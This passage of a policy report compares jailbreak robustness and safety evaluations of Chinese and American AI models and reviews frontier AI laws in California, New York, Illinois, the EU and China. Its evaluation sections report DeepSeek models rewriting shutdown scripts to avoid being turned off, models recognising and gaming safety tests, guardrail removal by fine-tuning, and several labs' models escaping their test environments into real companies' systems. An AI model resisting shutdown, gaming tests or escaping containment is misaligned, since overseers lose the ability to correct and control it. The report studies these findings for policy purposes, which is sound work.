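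CAISI's comparison was a reasonable way to find out what an American business would get if it downloaded a Chinese model and ran it unchanged. It favored the Chinese models in one respect, because CAISI left their trained refusals in place, and an attacker with the weights could remove them. But the comparison can't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. All the Chinese models were open-weight and had no filters, while all the American models were closed and had filters, so either the developer's country or the form of release could explain the difference in results.

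An American open-weight model can help separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of open weights, and NIST's 2025 evaluation included one, gpt-oss. NIST gives only a combined figure of 8 percent for the four US models. If that is a simple average, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three models refused everything, which is far below DeepSeek's 94 percent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a range of 5 to 12 percent for the US models, which would put gpt-oss at 12 percent or lower.

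This reasoning assumes that CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test, but the summary doesn't list the models used in each test. If it did, open release can't explain most of the 2025 gap, because OpenAI had trained an open-weight model to resist a common attack that DeepSeek's best model did not resist. TechRepublic writes that CAISI ran all the models from their weights, but this seems unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their developers don't publish the weights. Filters may therefore have improved the American average.

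Other American open-weight models may be less robust than gpt-oss. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark study, reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick almost never complied with direct harmful requests but complied about 30 percent of the time under jailbreaks. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed more than 30 percent of the time, while Claude models almost never did. The exact figures deserve little weight because the account is second-hand, but it describes an open and a closed American model failing at similar rates.

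How a model is released matters more once an attacker can retrain it. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusory Safety* that guardrails were easy to remove from DeepSeek R1 and from closed American models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune (train further on their own data). The American developers could at least withdraw access to fine-tuning.

Neither of CAISI's two safeguard comparisons included a European open-weight model. One would be another useful comparison because it would come from a democracy with different laws and from a developer with fewer resources than OpenAI. Without a result for the French developer Mistral, it's impossible to tell whether weaker safeguards are typical of Chinese developers or of smaller developers trying to catch up.

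### Differences among American models

American models also differ greatly from one another. In July 2026 the American research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the most secure model would cost over a hundred times as much to break as the least secure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no general-purpose jailbreak for either one below an estimated $14,000. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to break.

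All four models are American, so country can't explain the difference between them. Resources don't explain it well either, because Google is one of the world's richest companies. Google's result also shows that published practices are an imperfect guide to a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind came third in the Future of Life Institute's index, not far behind OpenAI, but in this test its model was in the same group as xAI's.

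### DeepSeek with and without filters

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, came closer to isolating the effect of filters by testing one model with and without them. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version DeepSeek released in August. The tests dealt with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) lists 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured what the model could do, 13 how it tended to behave and seven how well it resisted attack.

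When Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails around the model improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points. The developer and its country stayed the same, so guardrails alone can make a large difference in test results.

The guardrails helped most in biology, where GLM-5.2, tested without filters, did worst relative to American models that had them. The filters therefore probably explain some of that gap, and treating the biology results as a measure of how carefully Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 would probably overstate the difference between it and the American models. Subtracting Concordia's 47.3 points from CAISI's results would not correct for this, because the organisations tested different models with different questions.

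DeepSeek's V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models that Concordia AI tested, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. The August version was also much safer than the one released in April, so a comparison with American models could change considerably within four months.

### Monitoring models over time

In late 2025, Concordia launched a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each type of risk, the platform scores how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, and uses both scores to track the overall risk.

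The results in its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, did not split clearly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk. But the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply, while the cyber, biological and chemical risks of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose at first and then fell. Tencent's models became much riskier in biology. Open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, though open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. Only the GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 in a test using 31 kinds of jailbreak.

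Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved but that there had been no progress on loss of control. Commercial incentives may help explain this trend. A chatbot that gives a stranger instructions for an attack embarrasses its developer, who can often prevent this with more refusal training or another filter. An agent that disobeys its operator during a long task is harder to catch, and customers may rarely see it happen. If this explanation is right, it should apply in both countries.

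According to the headline of an August post, risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed an important threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the increase.

### Resistance to shutdown

Two Chinese evaluators have tested whether DeepSeek's models resist being shut down. In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

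Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. The similarity between 39 and 40 percent is probably a coincidence, because the models and tests were different. Both evaluators, however, found that the result depended heavily on the model's setup.

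Neither finding is evidence that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones. The published shutdown figures cover only DeepSeek's models, and during 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from their developers' tests. The figures do show that a business running an open-weight model takes over part of the developer's responsibility for safety, including the choice of instructions.

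Both evaluators also warn that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise that they were in a test, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the Chinese models.

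If models behave better when they recognise a test, older comparisons may have made American models look safer than they were. This bias would matter most in tests of deception or resistance to shutdown. It is less likely to explain the 2025 jailbreak results, since a model can refuse an openly malicious request without recognising the test.

### Who runs the tests

Both main evaluators have reasons to favour their own country's companies. A presidential plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST calls CAISI a key part of its efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published the DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Officials who wanted that conclusion might choose tests that favour American models, or emphasise the results that make Chinese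 models look worst.

DeepSeek paid Concordia, a consultancy based in Beijing, for the V4 Pro evaluation. They agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia says that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms help protect this report from DeepSeek's influence, but they do less to address Concordia's longer-term interest in working with Chinese developers. In Concordia's favour, the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

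The two organisations nevertheless agree on several points.

| Question | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are its abilities? | Weaker at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models | Below the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas |
| How well do its own safeguards work? | They block many openly malicious requests but allow practical work on exploits | They are much weaker under deliberate attack |
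| How does it compare with other Chinese models? | Probably more robust against hijacking, and answers fewer sensitive biology questions | Much safer than the April version |
| What happens when users run it themselves? | They can get around the safeguards | It breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails |

Some of these findings are inconvenient for the organisations that reported them, which makes them more believable. CAISI reported that no public attack had hijacked a Chinese model. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable US model, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. Concordia told its client that the model's safeguards failed under attack. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, adds that FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, so an American group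 and a Chinese one reached the same conclusion about the same family of models.

Bias can also affect which questions an evaluator asks. CAISI's published comparisons concentrate on Chinese models, as its instructions require, so they are less likely to draw attention to a weak American model. FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini help correct for this.

### How much of the gap remains

The age of the models could account for some of the difference between countries, since safeguards can improve quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain requests. Chinese developers trail the American frontier by about seven or eight months in capability, and a similar delay in safeguards could produce a large gap even if developers in both countries cared equally about safety.

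But age doesn't explain the 2025 results well, because DeepSeek released R1-0528 in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4. It also doesn't fully explain the results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released that model four months after Opus 4.6, which had similar cyber capabilities and was among the American models in CAISI's safety tests. Anthropic had therefore already shown that a model about as capable could have stronger protection, at least when the company ran the filters.

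Differences in resources are harder to rule out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes skilled staff, and filters use computing power, which is scarcer in China because of the US chip restrictions. None of these tests compares a Chinese and an American developer with similar resources. Still, priorities evidently matter as well as money, since Z.ai built a model that resisted every public hijacking attack, while Google and xAI, which are far richer, had weak safeguards in FAR.AI's test.

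In 2025, a substantial gap in jailbreak resistance probably remained between American and Chinese models even after allowing for open release, provided the test included gpt-oss. In 2026, the remaining gap looks smaller and less certain. The best Chinese model has nearly closed the gap on publicly known hijacking attacks. The gap in biology is still wide, though filters probably account for some of it. There is no good comparison between countries for loss of control.

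These adjustments help show how carefully developers train their models, but they don't reduce the danger from weights that are already public. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 benefits from the missing filters whether Z.ai released the weights because it is Chinese, needed users or was behind. An American company that released an equally capable model would create much the same danger.

CAISI could answer more of the question by running GLM-5.2 and an American open-weight model of similar age and ability on the same servers, first without filters and then with identical ones. Any difference in the first test would come from the models themselves, and the second test would show how much of that difference an ordinary business could remove by adding filters.

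## What enforceable rules require and whether they work

A developer that ignores its own voluntary safety framework risks little more than embarrassment. A law can change that if it meets four conditions. The duty must be clear enough that people can recognise a breach. Someone outside the company must be able to find out about breaches. The penalty must be large enough to matter to the people deciding whether to comply. An official with the authority and staff to impose it must be willing to do so. Missing one condition can make the others ineffective, since even a huge fine won't deter a breach that nobody can discover.

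Laws in three American states, the European Union and China now cover most of the leading developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois law do not apply until 2028. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and China's registration rule for public chatbots since August 2023.

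| Rules | Whom they cover | What they require by release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and a report on the model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
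| Illinois SB 315 | The same size of developer | The same as New York, with the framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also risk assessment and mitigation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall of the model |
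| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Registration and a security assessment | Orders to correct, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### What the developer has to do

The American laws mostly require documentation from developers. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone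 make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

The duty to publish is clear, but the developer decides how safe the model must be by choosing its own danger thresholds and precautions. SB 53 makes the developer's promises enforceable, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to that model.

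A developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic had included its old pledge to pause in such a framework, it could have legally dropped the pledge in much the same way as it did. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would partly close this gap by setting minimum standards for frameworks.

The EU asks for more in substance. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act doesn't specify how much the provider must reduce the risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can show compliance by following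 the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or prove it another way. The Code calls for risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.

China's duty is the easiest to recognise because the provider of a public service must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. Zhang and colleagues list what the provider must demonstrate, including that it upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. They find that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. A Chinese chatbot could therefore pass a demanding assessment that has little to do with loss of control.

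### Binding rules and guidance in China

Only some of China's many documents about AI safety bind companies, though foreigners sometimes cite them all as if they did. The main binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which set up the registration and assessment system, and the labelling rules in force since September 1, 2025. The labelling rules require visible notices on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden marks in the file's data. The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025 to cover AI risks, also binds companies.

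The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance. The 2025 version listed loss of human control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the risks, but a company that ignored it broke no law. The emergency guidelines of September 2025, which sort incidents into four levels of severity, are not legally binding either. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily promised to test models before making them public.

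Some guidance has practical force even though it isn't binding. A recommended national standard from April 2025 gives concrete criteria for the security assessment across 31 categories of risk. A company that needs the regulator's approval has a strong reason to meet the regulator's published criteria.

China has no general AI law. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed China's AI rules for a conference in June 2026, recommend that regulators make catastrophic-risk tests and safety frameworks compulsory. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 therefore goes beyond what these rules require.

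The two kinds of regime have adopted much the same rule on labelling. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU began to require machine-readable marks on synthetic content in August 2026, eleven months after China. The EU gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Regime type is a much better predictor of the political tests that Chinese chatbots must pass than of labelling rules.

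### How officials find out

Under the state laws, officials learn about most problems from the developer. California gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Its clause on loss of control applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which would require far greater damage. The clause that fits best covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour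 and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so shortening the deadline to 72 hours would not have helped.

Whistleblower protection has similar limits. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and made his accusations on X, and either fact would probably have excluded him from this protection. Legislators also removed protection for contractors from the bill. California's other whistleblower laws still apply, but they were not written to address catastrophic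 risk.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the other states do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other, or the developer to make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. This would be a real change for companies that reviewers have faulted for having no formal audit. However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A New York State Senate bill would introduce third-party verification in that state too.

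Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate for itself by demanding documents, evaluating models and requiring access to them. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These powers came too late for the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. Under the Code of Practice, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

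Chinese regulators have the earliest view, because the developer must come to them before launch. The public sees much less of what they find.

### How much a fine matters

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the Act's $500 million threshold, but only 0.002 percent for one earning $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026. The European maximum rises with a company's revenue.

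| Maximum penalty | Company earning $500 million | Company earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; a first violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (EU) | Slightly more than 3% | 3% |

For the larger company, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times New York's $1 million. In the earlier example, the developer gained $110 million by releasing its model early instead of finishing eight more weeks of tests. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if the company were certain to pay it. If the early release broke European law, the company would finish the tests if it saw more than about a 7 percent chance of paying the full $1.5 billion. Few regulators impose the maximum, so the chance of some penalty would have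 to be higher.

A state can fine a company for each violation, and the same conduct may break the law in three states. But at $1 million each, it would take more than a hundred separate violations for the fines to offset the gain in the example.

New York also has a rule that looks like a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid costs. A large developer might pay a single researcher more than that. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under the penalty clause of California's SB 53, even though some of the law's duties apply to them.

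Congress may add a heavier penalty. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, four days of fines would equal California's maximum for one violation. A month would cost $7.5 million, still only 0.015 percent of $50 billion, but the daily rate would at least give a company a reason to correct a breach quickly.

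Companies can face damages as well as fines, because the state laws leave existing rights to sue in place, and damages after a disaster could far exceed $1 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, therefore matters, although it imposes few burdens. As introduced in February, it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then reduce its exposure to damages, the largest penalty it faces, by publishing documents that SB 53 already requires.

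Governments can also take a product off the market. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and China can suspend a service. Losing the European market would hurt an American developer far more than any fine under SB 53. The US federal government has also ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, but it used emergency power rather than the state safety laws.

### Who can act, and who has

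Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and only the attorneys general of New York and Illinois can seek them under those states' laws. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations of the RAISE Act. Enforcement therefore depends on the priorities of one elected official in each state. That official also has other industries to police and needs technical staff to challenge a developer's account of its own tests. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public, and the penalty provisions in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

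State enforcers also face resistance from the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. A December 2025 executive order targeted such laws, but Zhang and colleagues write that the states' rules generally stand unless Congress overrides them.

The European Commission has moved faster. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the new powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Mills dates the requests to September 1 and says more than 30 providers received them. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore"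 (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that formal cases could open that month or in January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the report. So far the Commission has asked questions and made threats, but it has not fined either company or withdrawn a model.

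The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the escaped models were unreleased and being tested by their developer. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real companies' computers. But the Act describes such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an accident poorly. The Commission would have a stronger case over a model already on sale in Europe, because its developer would have a duty to assess and reduce its risks.

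Chinese regulators use their powers routinely. In June 2025 the internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a three-month campaign. Many of these were small apps, and the campaign's targets included face-swapping and "undressing" tools. The campaign shows that the regulator is willing and able to act, though on content and fraud rather than on the catastrophic risks that the American laws address.

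### Foreign developers and copied models

The laws mostly apply based on where a product is offered rather than where the company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe falls under the AI Act, and an American one that offers a public chatbot in China needs Chinese approval. If a foreign service doesn't comply, Chinese regulators can have it blocked.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's law has no such clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this wording could protect the Act from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden business elsewhere. In practice, few large developers could avoid markets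 as big as New York, California and Illinois. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

Whether the state laws bind a foreign company depends more on its size than its nationality. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, well below the $500 million threshold. Alibaba earns far more, but the laws cover it only if it trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Chinese developers have specialised in using less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models are larger, but a developer can make a model much more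 capable without a proportional increase in training. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more laws.

Open weights create another gap. SB 53 treats publishing them as deployment, so a large developer must release its risk report at the same time. But the law does little once someone has downloaded them. Removing a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars takes far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that would make someone a frontier developer, and hosting a copy doesn't make them one either. European officials could order a developer to withdraw a model, but they could not retrieve copies on private computers. China's registration rule applies to public services in China, so a company that only publishes weights for others to run appears to fall largely outside it.

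The laws also differ in how they treat a company's internal use of its models. The state laws come closest to covering it, since they require a developer's framework to address the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Europe, most duties begin when the developer puts a model on the market, and China's rules expressly exclude research and internal use that involve no public service.

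Internal use may carry the greatest loss-of-control risk, because developers give their newest models the most freedom there. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds Google to the companies whose models have reached outside their test environments. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

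### Do the rules change what companies do?

Some companies published safety documents close to legal deadlines. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, written for California and the EU, in May 2026, less than three months before the Commission gained its powers. xAI dated its Grok 4 model card August 20, 2025, 18 days after the EU's duties began. It had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice that summer.

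OpenAI's two frameworks are the more useful evidence because the company and its rivals are the same in both. Only under the voluntary framework can OpenAI's decision to release a dangerous model depend on what its competitors do, as one would expect if an enforceable rule made a company less willing to tie its safety to its competitors'. However, nobody outside OpenAI has seen it give up a release because of the newer, mandatory framework.

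Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before any of these laws applied to them, as California's legislators note in SB 53. The law may do more to make reluctant companies catch up than to make careful ones improve. It also did not prevent the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although it covered all three companies at the time.

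Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index although it had signed the European Code of Practice, while Meta, which refused to sign, scored almost a full grade higher. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so Mistral's result is fair evidence that a duty accomplishes little without an enforcer, but not that European rules fail once they are enforced. Mistral's grade in the next index will be better evidence about the enforced law, particularly if the company publishes more while its resources stay about the same.

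China's registration rule affected when companies released their models. Baidu offered its Ernie Bot to limited groups from March 2023 and opened it to the whole Chinese public on August 31, after receiving approval. But the rule did little for disclosure, since the regulator didn't require companies to inform the public. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for fewer than one in 25 of the models it counted. In all three places, companies respond most visibly to what officials can check.

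### Grok under several legal systems

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of minors. xAI offered the same tool almost everywhere, so its response is a rare chance to see whether a product's limits vary with local law.

xAI's first important restriction followed payment. On January 9, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures while leaving the ability to those who paid. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On January 12 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's Attorney General announced an investigation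 two days later.

On January 14, X announced two limits. The first would apply everywhere and stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The second would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images were illegal. The same request could therefore succeed or fail depending on where the user was, although the developer, the model and the competition were the same.

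This is good evidence that jurisdiction in the country of use can change a developer's conduct. xAI's home country stayed the same throughout. Regime type explains little, since elected governments in Europe, Asia and America all pressed the company within the same two weeks. It is harder to say why X imposed the worldwide limit. It may have feared the British fine, wanted its service back in Indonesia and Malaysia, or tried to contain the damage to its reputation and advertising business.

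Despite the written limits, Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement could still often obtain sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Later in the year, the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that make non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026.

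Governments relied on older laws on platforms and sexual imagery rather than any of the frontier safety laws. Sexualised images do not meet the American definition of catastrophic risk, however harmful they are. The victims were identifiable, evidence of the breach was public from the start, and British law allowed a fine large enough to worry a global company. Officials would have much less evidence if a developer took a dangerous shortcut in testing an unreleased model.

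### Who shapes the rules

Companies try to influence the laws that bind them, and the American laws became milder before they took effect. California cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. After the governor signed the RAISE Act, New York cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These cuts alone don't prove that lobbying caused them, because legislators had other reasons to compromise, including the wish to match each other's laws.

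Leading developers then supported some of the resulting laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, which requires audits. That law passed the state's House unanimously. Careful companies may want their rivals to bear the same burdens, which fits the earlier argument that delay hurts a company less if everyone has to wait. Or they may have seen a chance to settle for small fines and rules that mostly describe what they already do.

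The dispute intensified on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

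One argument for a narrow power to block models is that officials could abuse a broader one. Overriding state law would also spare companies from reporting the same incident to several agencies. But Anthropic would benefit if a federal law replaced the states' rules with weaker ones, whatever its motive, which the leak does not establish. The leak does show that a company with a reputation for caution can propose limits on regulators that many of its usual allies reject.

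Opponents of safety laws also accuse large developers of wanting regulation because it keeps smaller ones out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November proposals for federal rules "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The economic argument is reasonable. Lawyers, auditors and safety tests cost a lot regardless of how many customers a company has, so the same requirement takes a larger share of a small company's budget. If a start-up also needs government permission to train a model, a rival with better connections may get it sooner.

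Amodei answered a similar charge in October 2025 by saying that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect start-ups. That slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report and disclose critical incidents. But the heavier duties and the civil penalties fall on the incumbents. In Illinois and New York, the large developers also pay for administering the law. A company whose revenue is about to cross the threshold might find the new duties unwelcome, but a business with $500 million in sales can afford to write a safety framework.

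The argument that regulation favors incumbents is therefore weak against SB 53 and its counterparts as they stand. It would be stronger against a licensing system or a compulsory delay before training, because waiting could ruin a company with only one product. The changes legislators made suggest that incumbents can benefit in another way, by accepting light duties they already meet, keeping the fines small, and then asking Congress to stop any state from demanding more.

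## Government power over developers and authoritarian use

Laws such as California's SB 53 are meant to protect the public from AI developers, but they give people little protection from a government that wants to use a developer's models to watch, censor or coerce them. Such a government can direct a domestic developer, or buy or download a model from another country. In a democracy, officials could also turn AI against the courts, legislators and voters who hold them to account. The developer's home country matters to a different degree in each case.

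### How Beijing can direct a company

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, argued in a 2024 essay that foreigners pay too much attention to the wording of the intelligence law, because little would stop Chinese officials from demanding the same help without it.

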